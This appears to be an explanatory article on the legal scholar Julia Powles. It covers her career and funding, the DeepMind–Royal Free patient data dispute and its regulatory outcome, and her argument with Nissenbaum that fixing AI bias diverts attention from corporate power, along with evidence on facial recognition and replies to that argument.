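# Julia Powles on Big Tech Power and Technical Fixes in AI

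## Julia Powles's career and the ideas needed to follow the argument

Julia Powles is a legal scholar who works on privacy, intellectual property and the law and politics of data and artificial intelligence. Since July 2025 she has been executive director of the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which its law and engineering schools run jointly. In much of her best-known work, she examines dealings between public bodies and companies in Google's corporate group.

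Powles argues that a few very large technology companies ("Big Tech") hold too much power over AI because nobody else can match their data, computing power and reach. In her view, governments let this happen by not holding those companies to the rules that bind other industries. When an AI system does harm, the usual response is a technical fix, meaning a change to data, code or a model that is offered as the solution to a social or political problem. Powles thinks these fixes, especially removing bias, use up attention and money while people neglect to ask whether the system should exist and who controls it. She calls this a diversion, and says the same of worry about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields).

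The argument rests on three cases and a 2018 essay on AI bias that Powles wrote with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The earliest of these is a deal in which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, passed patient records to Google's AI company DeepMind. The other two cases are ventures from the Google group, a planned district in Toronto and a drone delivery service. Powles's profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes her as co-leader of "successful public investigations" into the hospital deal and the Toronto project. Stanford PACS's *Julia Powles*, a listing for a visiting post in 2024, has the same sentence, so "successful" is probably her own judgment.

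### Career

Powles studied genetics, biophysics and law in Australia. Her first listed publication, from 2006, is a plant physiology paper on what happens to a leaf's pores after the leaf is cut off. UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles* lists a science degree with honours from the Australian National University (2004), degrees in law and science from the University of Western Australia (2006), a postgraduate law degree from Oxford (2009) and a doctorate in law from Cambridge (2015). She also clerked for a judge of the Federal Court of Australia and worked at the law firm MinterEllison.

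Her early legal papers are mostly about patents, and for several years she wrote an annual review of British patent decisions. According to re:publica's *Dr. Julia Powles*, a 2017 conference biography, she was a speechwriter for the head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, and a contributing editor and policy fellow at the Guardian. At Cambridge she wrote with computer scientists about how to build legal requirements into cloud computing systems. By 2018, the year of her essay with Nissenbaum, she was a research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute and at Cornell Tech, according to Carnegie Council's *Julia Powles*.

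Powles has continued her technical collaborations. In 2025 she co-authored "We Need Responsible, Application-Driven AI Research", a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Her criticism of the industry does not extend to AI research as such.

She moved to the University of Western Australia in 2019 and directed its Tech & Policy Lab from 2020 to 2025. She had founded the lab with Jacqueline Alderson, a specialist in biomechanics and machine learning. Its main theme was what Powles called lawlessness. At the launch, she said "there is no jurisdiction in the world" with laws and institutions "to effectively govern the tech ecosystem" (University of Western Australia, *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges*, 2020). This is a sweeping claim. The European Union's data protection regulation had by then applied for two years, so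 the claim depends on the word "effectively", which Powles tries to justify in the case studies.

She has also advised governments. The University of Western Australia's *Julia Powles* lists her as a member of Australia's national robotics strategy committee (2022–24) and the federal attorney-general's reference group on copyright and AI (2024–25). She also sat on the expert panel for a parliamentary inquiry into generative AI in schools and universities.

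In May 2025, UCLA announced Powles's appointment as executive director of its Institute for Technology, Law and Policy (ITLP). In UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025), she spoke of building a Southern Californian "counterweight" in technology policy. She also leads technology policy for DataX, a university-wide data science initiative. In December 2026, UCLA School of Law's *Engage With ITLP* still listed her as executive director.

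Powles takes the same position in her recent statements. In UCLA School of Law's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*, from July 2026, she rejects the common story that technology advances too fast for lawmakers to keep up. She thinks ordinary safeguards were available but nobody applied them to AI. Citing UNESCO's education leadership, she says a new textbook often has to pass several reviews before it enters a school, whereas ChatGPT reached millions of students with virtually none.

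### Who paid for the two centres

Powles criticises ties between technology companies and the academics who study them, so readers can fairly ask who has paid for her own work.

The Western Australian lab opened as the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab, with $4.8 million (presumably Australian dollars) from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. The foundation made its gifts in 2020 and 2021 and has no continuing affiliation with the lab, according to the University of Western Australia's *UWA Tech & Policy Lab*. The lab later dropped the Minderoo name, and the Stanford listing for February to June 2024 uses the new one. Its other support came from government, the university and industry, though the university names no industry supporter in its account of the lab's funding. Australia's foreign ministry gave one large grant for work with the Indian think tank IT for Change.

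The lab's founding money came from Minderoo Foundation, a funder outside the technology industry that already agreed with Powles, the lab's director. Minderoo's *Frontier Technology* (2022) gives the aim of its technology programme as "to dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society", and the foundation pursued that aim partly through shareholder activism. Powles also contributed to the programme. In *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*, the University of Oxford called her the architect of the Tech Impact Network, Minderoo's group of university partners.

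UCLA's institute has a more mixed set of backers, most of whom began funding it before Powles arrived. It opened in January 2020 with a five-year grant of $10.25 million. UCLA School of Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020) lists four donors: the Charles Koch Foundation, the philanthropist Brad Jones, the Troesh family foundation, and the Anthony and Jeanne Pritzker family foundation. The Koch foundation gave $4 million, nearly two-fifths of the total, according to its *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020). The grant would have ended around the start of 2025, some months before Powles took over.

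Companies have paid for smaller things. The Chinese technology group Alibaba helped sponsor a copyright symposium the institute hosted in March 2024. Seven law firms, including the Silicon Valley firms Fenwick and Wilson Sonsini, gave $28,000 for a careers day in February 2025, according to the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The institute also lists employees of Harvey and Legora, two companies that sell AI to lawyers, among its people.

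The largest sum linked to Google comes from a lawsuit in which users accused the company of storing their locations even after they switched off a setting called "Location History". Google settled for $62 million without admitting liability. Split among an estimated 247.7 million people, that would have been at most 25 cents each, so the trial court sent what remained after legal fees and costs to non-profit groups that work on internet privacy. Lawyers call this a *cy pres* award. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy announced in its *Annual Report 2023-24* that it stood to receive $1 million. Objectors appealed, but a divided Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, upheld the settlement on 26 August 2026 in *In re Google Location History Litigation*, with $42.64 million to go to 21 recipients.

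Such an award gives a company less leverage than a sponsorship does, because a judge approves it and the company cannot renew or withhold it the following year. However, Google and the other side in the case proposed the list of recipients together.

### Data controllers, data processors and direct care

The dispute over the Royal Free's records depends on a few terms from British law. Data protection law distinguishes a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a data processor, which handles the data only on a controller's instructions.

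Suppose a hospital X-rays a woman's broken wrist and keeps the image on servers that a software company runs. The hospital is the controller because it chose to take the image and decides who may see it and how long to keep it. The company is a processor as long as it does only what the hospital has told it to do. If the company copies the image into a collection it is using to develop its own product, it has chosen its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal ground and has to answer to the patient directly. A company that the contract describes as a processor is still a controller if it in fact makes the decisions.

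Direct care is a term from a separate body of rules, which covers the duty of confidentiality that clinicians owe to patients. It means treatment or monitoring of an identified patient by that patient's clinicians. In the example, the surgeon who will set the woman's wrist opens the X-ray, and a physiotherapist later reads the surgeon's notes. Neither asks her to sign a form. British rules let them assume she agrees, which is called implied consent, because people who seek treatment expect those who treat them to share what they need to know.

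Implied consent goes only as far as that expectation. If the hospital sent the company every patient's X-rays from the past five years, with names attached, to test a program for spotting fractures, the test would do nothing for the patients' treatment. Most of them would have gone home long ago. The hospital would have to ask for their consent, find another legal route, or remove whatever identifies them.

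A company can follow the hospital's instructions as a data processor even when the hospital's own use of the data falls outside direct care. The difficult cases are systems that hold everybody's records so they can issue alerts about the few who become seriously ill. Such a system plainly serves the care of those few, but a central question about the Royal Free's deal with DeepMind was whether it also counted as direct care for everyone else.

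### Algorithmic bias and fairness metrics

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically produces worse errors or outcomes for some groups of people than for others. Researchers detect it with fairness metrics, which are numerical tests of whether a system treats groups alike. Different metrics can produce opposite results for the same system.

Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will commit another crime, and a court uses it on two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend.

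| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Future reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and do reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reoffenders the tool finds | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders the tool wrongly flags | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

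The tool treats the groups identically on two metrics but not on the third, the false positive rate. People in the first group who will never reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the second.

Careless programming is not the cause. The gap follows from arithmetic once the groups differ in how many people reoffend. Write *p* for the share of a group that will reoffend, *r* for the share of reoffenders that the tool finds, and *v* for the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then

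false positive rate = *r* × (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *v*) / *v*)

With *r* and *v* both at 0.8, the first group's false positive rate is 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.20 and the second group's is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05. If *r* and *v* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ unless the tool finds no reoffenders or never flags the wrong person.

An engineer can still close the gap, but the tool will perform worse in one of the groups. One way is to make the tool more cautious about the first group until its false positive rate falls to 5%. If flags are to stay 80% reliable, the tool will then find only 10 of that group's 50 reoffenders, down from 40. Another way is to let the rate in the second group rise to 20%. The tool would then flag 16 people there wrongly and 16 correctly, so a flag in that group would be right only half the time. Choosing between these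 options means deciding who should bear the mistakes, which can't be settled mathematically. The choice also leaves aside whether a judge should see such a score at all, which is the kind of question Powles wants people to ask first.

The figures of 50 and 20 also need scrutiny, because nobody can observe reoffending directly. The builders of such tools generally count new arrests or convictions instead, and those depend on where the police look. The first symposium at UCLA's institute, held in January 2020, five years before Powles came, dealt with algorithms in criminal justice and included ways to reduce their bias. Bill Kisliuk, a spokesman for the law school, told the student newspaper that AI could drive profiling if software sends police to neighbourhoods where most people belong to one ethnic group (Oruganti, 2020, *New institute explores implications of modern technology on public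 policy*). More patrols there would lead to more arrests, which would raise that group's recorded rate of reoffending whether or not its members had committed more crimes. A tool could then score well on every metric in the table when measured against arrest records, but still be wrong about who reoffends.

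## The DeepMind–Royal Free patient data deal

In July 2015, doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several public hospitals, approached DeepMind about building software. DeepMind, which had never supplied healthcare services, worked with the trust to develop Streams, a smartphone app that alerts hospital staff to possible acute kidney injury. This sudden loss of kidney function contributes to about 40,000 deaths a year in Britain. The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for the project without asking or telling them.

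Powles wrote the main critique of the deal with Hal Hodson, the journalist who had revealed its scale in New Scientist on 29 April 2016. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) covers July 2015 to October 2016. They worked from the contract, a later memorandum, the trust's answers to freedom of information requests, and talks by Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led its health work.

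DeepMind complained to the journal on 15 May 2017, two months after the paper came out. Six of its staff and advisers listed 37 alleged errors of fact and 10 objections under the journal's guidelines for authors. One objection was that only 28 of the 102 references came from academic publications. In *Editorial DeepMind*, the journal's editor, Kun (2018), printed the complaint and rejected the objections about guidelines, but left the alleged errors for the authors to answer. In *Response to DeepMind*, Powles and Hodson (2018) replied to all 47 points and maintained that most of them were differences of interpretation.

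### The agreement and the public account of it

The trust and Google UK signed an eight-page information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. The trust began its privacy assessment nine days later. On 18 November, records started moving to a data centre that Google had hired. According to Powles and Hodson, the records included every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010 and five years of blood tests, as well as diagnoses and treatments such as the setting of broken bones. Live tests of the app began in December.

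DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held or that the records identified patients. The public learned this from Hodson's article, five months after the transfer began. On 10 November 2016, the trust and DeepMind replaced the agreement, which still had almost a year to run, with two more detailed contracts.

Both parties publicly gave kidney injury as their reason for holding the data, but the agreement also covered tools for diagnosis and "decision support" that could apply to almost any illness. A January 2016 memorandum, which the trust released only after a freedom of information request, listed further plans, such as predicting deaths and readmissions and managing beds.

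DeepMind replied that it had never hidden its wider ambitions. Suleyman had told the Guardian at the launch that the company also hoped to work on sepsis alerts. Powles and Hodson answered that a hope for future work differs from a "purpose", which in data protection law is the reason that justifies holding a particular set of data. Kidney injury was the only purpose the parties had given for holding these records, so Powles and Hodson judged the transfer against that.

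### Whether every patient was in direct care

Under the Data Protection Act 1998, an organisation could use health records without explicit consent if it needed them for medical purposes and the people handling them owed patients a professional duty of confidentiality or its equivalent. NHS confidentiality rules were stricter. For anything beyond direct care, such as research or planning services, the trust needed explicit consent or the health secretary's approval on patients' behalf. It had neither, so it relied on implied consent for direct care.

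Powles and Hodson tested that justification against the number of patients involved. The trust said that acute kidney injury affects more than one in six inpatients, so as many as five in six might never need the app. They conceded that the division was less clear than this, because Streams also monitored people who turned out not to have the condition. But the records included those of people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left hospital years earlier or had died. Powles and Hodson argued that if a chance of future kidney injury was enough, DeepMind could hold the records of every NHS patient in the country.

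DeepMind's best argument was that nobody can predict which patients will need an alert. A fit 25-year-old can develop kidney injury after appendicitis, just as an 80-year-old can after breaking a hip. The software looks for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so it has to compare each new result with older ones. DeepMind added that other hospital systems and the commercial systems family doctors use keep everyone's history for the same reason.

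In their reply, Powles and Hodson distinguished an app that sends alerts from a general record system. They thought the hospital should hold back the full record until a clinical need arose. In 2017 they had suggested that Streams could wait to fetch a patient's history until that patient had the blood test. DeepMind called this unsafe and pointed out that neither author was a clinician, but it did not explain what would go wrong if the history arrived with the test. Powles and Hodson answered only that they had examined the deal against the law, not clinical opinion. That answer is incomplete, because the legal test was whether the use of the data was necessary, which depends partly on whether a safe system could work with less.

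The argument from prediction is much weaker for the first fourteen months, because Streams did not go into regular use until January 2017. DeepMind was, by its own account, developing the app with simulated data before then, and the authors asked why it had needed everybody's real records at that point. Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, took a similar view in a letter to the trust in February 2017. She reasoned that staff could not rely on an app that was still being tested, so any help it gave patients was secondary to the purpose of the transfer. Sky News revealed the letter on the day DeepMind sent its complaint, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017).

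DeepMind also argued that a hospital cannot practically ask everyone for consent before it installs new software. Telling people is easier, and Powles and Hodson gave the example of a 2015 project around Bristol. The organisers posted information to everyone in the community about plans to link their records, and let them opt out. The Royal Free publicised an opt-out only in May 2016, after Hodson's article.

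### Who controlled the data

The agreement named the trust as data controller and DeepMind as a processor, which may act only on the controller's instructions. But Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, because it stored, structured and formatted the data and had expertise the trust could not match.

They compared the deal to an example in the data protection regulator's guidance, in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company is also a controller because it uses its own secret methods to decide what data to collect and how to analyse it.

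DeepMind based its answer on the same guidance, which reserves seven decisions for a controller, including what data to collect, whom to give it to and how long to keep it. A processor may still choose its own computer systems and storage methods. DeepMind said the trust had made all seven decisions. If that is right, the tracking company is a poor comparison, because that company chose which data to collect.

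The authors found their best evidence after publication, when Hodson asked the trust for any instructions it had sent to DeepMind and the trust could provide only the original agreement.

That made the wording of the agreement more important, and the 2017 paper overreached in saying there was no written evidence that DeepMind would act only on the trust's instructions. DeepMind quoted a clause that required this and added that it "will only use the personal data to provide the services under this Agreement". The agreement also kept the data within the European Economic Area and gave the trust a right to audit. Still, the services could cover almost any illness, so the clause was looser than DeepMind suggested. The agreement did not expressly forbid DeepMind to combine the records with Google's other data or to use AI on them.

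DeepMind read the paper as an accusation of illegal data mining. Powles and Hodson replied that they had never alleged misuse, or that Google was looking at patients' records. They argued that the contract and the institutions around it gave too little protection against either. Some of their wording had made this misreading more likely, such as the remark that Google "now has the potential to know even more" about patients in North London. They also noted that DeepMind had applied in October 2015 for ethics approval to use machine learning to predict kidney injury, and received it the next month. DeepMind said it had not used machine learning on the trust's records, and it would have needed further approvals to do so.

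The authors got one point of regulation wrong when they wrote that DeepMind had skipped a registration the medical devices regulator required before live tests. In May 2017 the regulator told them that testing had required no registration. They defended their original deduction as sound given what they knew at the time. They also admitted that they could have chosen a better word than "expertise" when they wrote that DeepMind had none specific to health.

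### Data value and market power

Powles and Hodson would have objected to the terms of such deals even if the Royal Free had followed every rule. They pointed to two research projects for which DeepMind did obtain approval. Moorfields Eye Hospital provided a million anonymised eye scans, and University College London Hospitals provided 700 scans for work on head and neck cancer. DeepMind would keep the algorithms it trained on these scans. They saw the chance to train on NHS data as DeepMind's compensation, and said nobody had asked the public whether this was a fair exchange. They suggested that the NHS could take a stake in the products or get them free or at a discount.

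Only a public health service could have produced these datasets, and Powles and Hodson argued that the first company to train on them would gain a lead. The NHS could give rivals the same access later, but those rivals would have less reason to repeat the work. Powles and Hodson had heard that startups were already avoiding areas where DeepMind was active. They warned that one company might come to control the analysis of health data in Britain, though they did not predict that this would happen. They also doubted that software was the obvious remedy, since hiring more nurses to keep patients hydrated might do as much to prevent harm from kidney injury.

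DeepMind denied that it was a first mover, because IBM, Microsoft, GE and Siemens had sold similar services to health systems for decades. It added that the NHS kept ownership of the data. The authors answered that they meant DeepMind was the first mover on these datasets, and that nobody else had ever had access to the Moorfields scans. DeepMind's point about ownership does not address their argument that most of the commercial value lies in the trained algorithms. But the authors had little evidence beyond anecdotes that rivals were staying away.

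### The Information Commissioner's ruling

Elizabeth Denham, then Britain's data protection regulator as Information Commissioner, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. According to her office's notice, *Royal Free* (ICO, 2017), patients had not been adequately informed and could not reasonably have expected this use of their records. She could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but instead asked it to sign a formal undertaking. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a new privacy assessment and commission an outside audit. It could keep using Streams in the meantime.

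The law firm Mishcon de Reya reported breaches of four of the Act's principles: fair and lawful processing, limits on excessive data, respect for individuals' rights, and security. The finding on excessive data supports the authors' complaint that the trust had sent too much. The breach of the security principle probably concerned the contract, since the Act covered processors' contracts under that principle and DeepMind said nobody had raised concerns about the safety of the data.

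Denham did not, however, adopt Powles and Hodson's view on joint control. She described the relationship as "one of a data controller to a data processor", in a letter quoted in A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017). Powles and Hodson called this inconclusive because she had accepted the parties' description without giving evidence for it. She made findings against the trust but none against DeepMind.

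A&O Shearman went further and called DeepMind's involvement largely a red herring, because most of the same breaches would have occurred if the hospital had built and tested the app itself. This is a serious objection to using the ruling as evidence against Big Tech, since the organisation that broke the law was a public hospital. The objection does not affect the authors' argument about who profits from NHS data, which Denham was not asked to settle.

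DeepMind nevertheless accepted some blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that the company had thought too little about patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." They also conceded that the 2015 agreement should have been more detailed and that they should have publicised the work from the start. Seven weeks earlier, King had signed the complaint disputing the paper's charge of secrecy as "factually incorrect".

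### The audit and the dispute over confidentiality

The trust hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit and published the result in June 2018. According to Royal Free London's summary, the auditors found that the trust's use of Streams was lawful and that DeepMind used the records only to provide the app. They also found that Streams contained no AI and simply applied a decision tree used throughout the NHS. But King (2018) explained in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* that the undertaking called for an audit of the current arrangements. A favourable result could not show that the original transfer had been lawful.

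Caldicott (National Data Guardian, 2018) disputed the auditors' argument that a disclosure breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. She replied that the test should be what patients reasonably expect, and that the auditors had relied heavily on a case that predated the Human Rights Act and concerned anonymised data. She repeated that testing an app on 1.6 million identifiable records was not direct care. She also questioned whether using so much data was proportionate, even in the finished system, when relatively few patients would benefit. This was close to Powles and Hodson's original objection, though she did not doubt that Streams was useful.

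The Commissioner closed the case in July 2019 with no outstanding concerns about how the trust was then using the data. The following month, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott still maintained that implied consent had been the wrong basis for the original transfer. She had acknowledged in 2018 that only a court could rule on the law of confidence.

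### Evidence on whether Streams helped

*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency patients at the Royal Free Hospital with those at Barnet Hospital, which belonged to the same trust but did not use Streams. It covered about 2,600 cases of kidney injury from before and after the app's introduction. Its authors included Suleyman and all six people who had signed DeepMind's complaint.

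Their main measure was recovery, defined as a patient's creatinine falling to no more than 120% of its usual level by discharge. They found no sudden improvement when Streams was introduced. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no change, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.87, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. Survival and the need for dialysis showed no clear change either. The trend in recovery at the Royal Free improved afterwards, but the difference from Barnet was not statistically significant.

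Staff did get better at spotting the condition. In 508 cases that the researchers checked against clinical notes, the share that staff missed fell from 12.4% (33 of 266) to 3.3% (8 of 242). But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the hospital had introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol with the app, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from Streams.

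In a companion study, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*, Connell, Black and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 staff, 16 of them on the response team. One kidney doctor guessed that the app saved "at least a couple of hours in a day", and a nurse believed it had saved lives. Some junior staff said it gave them more work, and others complained of false alerts from the NHS algorithm. Together, the evaluations support a claim of faster recognition but not yet of better health, so Caldicott's question about proportionality remains open.

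### The end of Streams and the patients' claim

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health UK, and the trust signed new agreements with Google in September 2019, according to Royal Free London. DeepMind had promised that the records would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", but the move made Streams itself a Google product. This made the authors' demand for written guarantees look reasonable, although it did not mean that Google had combined the records with data about its users.

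Google confirmed in August 2021 that it was withdrawing the app. Powles and Hodson had worried that an early lead would entrench the company in the NHS, but that did not happen, at least with Streams.

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million people. English law lets one person represent a group only if all its members have the same interest in the claim. His lawyers therefore sought damages that every patient could claim, whatever their individual circumstances. As a result, the case could be no stronger than the weakest patient's claim, and some patients' records contained very little private information.

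The High Court dismissed *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* in May 2023 because it saw no realistic prospect that every member of the group could win more than trivial damages. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Neither court ruled on whether the trust had been entitled to send the records to DeepMind.

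## Why Powles calls AI bias and superintelligence diversions

After the Royal Free dispute, Powles turned to the way people talk about AI in general. In May 2018 she gave the closing talk at a conference on AI ethics at the Carnegie Council in New York. Powles told the audience that they had discussed AI all day without mentioning any of the main companies developing it. She then described five "seductive diversions" from questions about power:

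- Philosophical diversions are puzzles such as the trolley problem (whether to let a runaway trolley kill several people or steer it towards one), which allow scholars to discuss a toy world because power in the real one is too hard.
- Rhetorical diversions are abstract words such as "algorithm", which hide the people whom a system disadvantages.
- The existential diversion is worry about superintelligence, which people can argue over without ever having to be right in their own lifetimes.
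- Procedural diversions are "multi-stakeholder" bodies, which give companies a seat beside civil society groups and care so much about participation that they never decide anything of substance.
- Inversionary diversions put part of a problem, or somebody else's problem, in place of the whole, as when people reduce the harms of AI to bias or answer calls for regulation by pointing at China.

### The 2018 essay on bias

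Powles developed the point about bias with Helen Nissenbaum in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published on Medium on 7 December 2018. Nissenbaum had helped to found the study of bias in computer systems, co-writing a 1996 paper whose definition of it researchers still cite. She and Powles accepted that algorithmic bias is real, but objected that people in universities and business had made fairness their whole objective and were arguing over which mathematical version of it to use.

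They thought that treating bias as a computational problem hides its social causes. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an algorithm that could equalise a college's admission offers between groups. Everyone might then feel less need to improve the high schools in poor neighbourhoods.

Powles and Nissenbaum also argued that successfully fixing bias can do harm. If a facial recognition system works badly on women of colour because its training data include few of them, engineers can add more images of them. But this improves a surveillance tool and makes those women easier to classify.

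Powles and her co-author thought the most dangerous problem was that work on bias crowds out a larger question: "Should we be building these systems at all?" According to Ferrari's (2018) summary from the following week, *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues?*, they also asked who is best placed to build such systems and who decides. They wanted accountability mechanisms outside the companies, and for society to be able to stop using a system that does it too much harm.

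They argued that the diversion works through a strategic concession. A company admits to bias but presents it as a side effect of innovation, like job losses, and the spread of AI still looks inevitable. Because nobody can remove bias completely by technical means, the company can keep announcing improvements indefinitely, even when it has only changed which people the system harms.

Companies did take up the subject of AI bias. In 2018 Facebook announced a tool called Fairness Flow and IBM released AI Fairness 360, and in March 2019 Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million research programme on fairness with the US National Science Foundation, as The Intercept (2019) reported. This is evidence that the industry was comfortable with the topic. It is much harder to establish whether the same researchers would otherwise have studied who controls AI. The essay also exaggerates when it blames deference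 to technologists for limiting "the entire imagination of ethics, law, and the media", since only a year before it was published the Information Commissioner had ruled against the Royal Free on grounds unrelated to bias.

### Facial recognition as a test

In her talk, Powles took the facial recognition example from a recent MIT study, almost certainly *Gender Shades* (2018). Computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They grouped the faces by skin tone and sex and counted how often each program got the person's sex wrong. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. According to Silk's *Correcting Bias in A.I.* (2022), Microsoft's program was wrong about one in five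 darker-skinned women and one in 17 darker-skinned men.

These programs predict a person's sex but do not identify anyone, although Powles described them as facial recognition, as many people still do. The study therefore could not show how often a police system would mistake one woman for another.

Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, do measure this, and they show that recognition has improved greatly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the best program for comparing two mugshots missed only one true match in 500, at a setting that allowed one false match in a million. Accuracy still falls in harder conditions. The best program for searching a collection of mugshots missed about one match in 30 when it compared photographs from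 a kiosk with visa pictures.

Large gaps between groups remain, mostly in false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches largely to poor photographs, but it finds false matches even in pristine ones, because the program rates some people's faces as similar. Having too few training images of a group can make false matches more common. In the March 2025 results, when comparing photographs of different people, the top program wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000.

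Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and mislabelled photographs may distort them. But on average the ten best programs also had a false match rate about 23 times higher for West Africans as a whole than for Eastern Europeans. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company sees only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups.

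Powles and Nissenbaum's warning about surveillance applies differently to missed matches and false matches. Reducing missed matches does extend surveillance, because a missed match hides a person from the system. A false match identifies the wrong person. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after a program matched him to a grainy photograph of a hooded man. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests of this kind had been documented in the United States, mostly of Black people. Error rates differ most between groups for false matches, so closing those gaps would mainly protect people like Gatlin. It would also make the system more useful to the police, who could rely more on its alerts.

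Inaccurate face recognition does not protect minorities from surveillance either. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods with large non-white populations. Its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. These errors added to the harm of the company's decision to focus surveillance on those neighbourhoods.

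The essay is more convincing when it argues that accuracy cannot make a system acceptable. The Chinese government has used face recognition widely to watch the Uyghurs, and a more accurate system would only help it do so. As face recognition has become more accurate, its use has grown to about a tenth of US police departments, though this does not prove that work on bias caused the growth. The Federation recommends restricting face recognition where the harm outweighs the benefit, but it excludes mass surveillance from its report, which is the kind of narrowing Powles and Nissenbaum criticized.

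Some laws now ban particular uses of AI, however accurate the system is. By early 2020, several American cities had barred their police from using facial recognition. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately. It also forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. In a narrower ban, US regulators barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing false matches and poor safeguards.

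### Replies to the essay

Abebe and colleagues cite the essay and agree that technology cannot solve injustice by itself. But they think computer scientists can help people who want larger changes, and they use *Gender Shades* as an example. Microsoft and IBM responded by improving their software, which is the outcome Powles and Nissenbaum feared. Further research and campaigning then led governments to question, limit or ban facial recognition. In this case, measuring bias helped people ask whether the system should be used at all.

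They also argue that stating a goal precisely gives the public something to dispute. Some courts assess people awaiting trial with software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing. The legal question is the narrower one of whether the person will flee or hurt someone. Many people miss hearings because they have no transport or confused the date, so a high score can make a harmless defendant look dangerous. Critics can see this mismatch because the designers had to state what the software would predict.

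Technical experts can also tell officials that a proposed system will not work. One group told the US immigration enforcement agency that no computational method could reliably judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The agency later dropped the plan.

Abebe and colleagues admit that such criticism can misfire, because officials who hear that a tool is inaccurate may simply order a more accurate one. They credit the programmer Nabil Hassein with first saying publicly that making facial recognition equally accurate for all races is a different project from restricting its use by the police. Hassein made this central objection in August 2017, nine months before Powles's talk.

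Eleven days after the essay appeared, Sebastian Benthall, who writes about technology and institutions, criticized it from the opposite direction in a blog post. Its title called the politics of AI ethics itself a "seductive diversion" from repairing capitalism. Abebe and colleagues report his view that debates about technology may really be debates about capitalism, but that people avoid saying so because novelty attracts more attention. He thought the focus on engineers and technology companies "serves as a moral smokescreen" for deeper problems.

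Benthall's post shows a weakness in the idea of a diversion, which is that almost any subject is a diversion from some larger one. Powles says that bias distracts people from corporate power, but Benthall can say that corporate power distracts them from capitalism. To show that attention to bias does harm, a critic needs evidence that it displaced something else, and the history of *Gender Shades* suggests that it sometimes does the reverse.

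The phrase still caught on. By 2022, *Economies of Virtue*, a book on AI ethics, listed "a seductive diversion" among critics' descriptions of the field.

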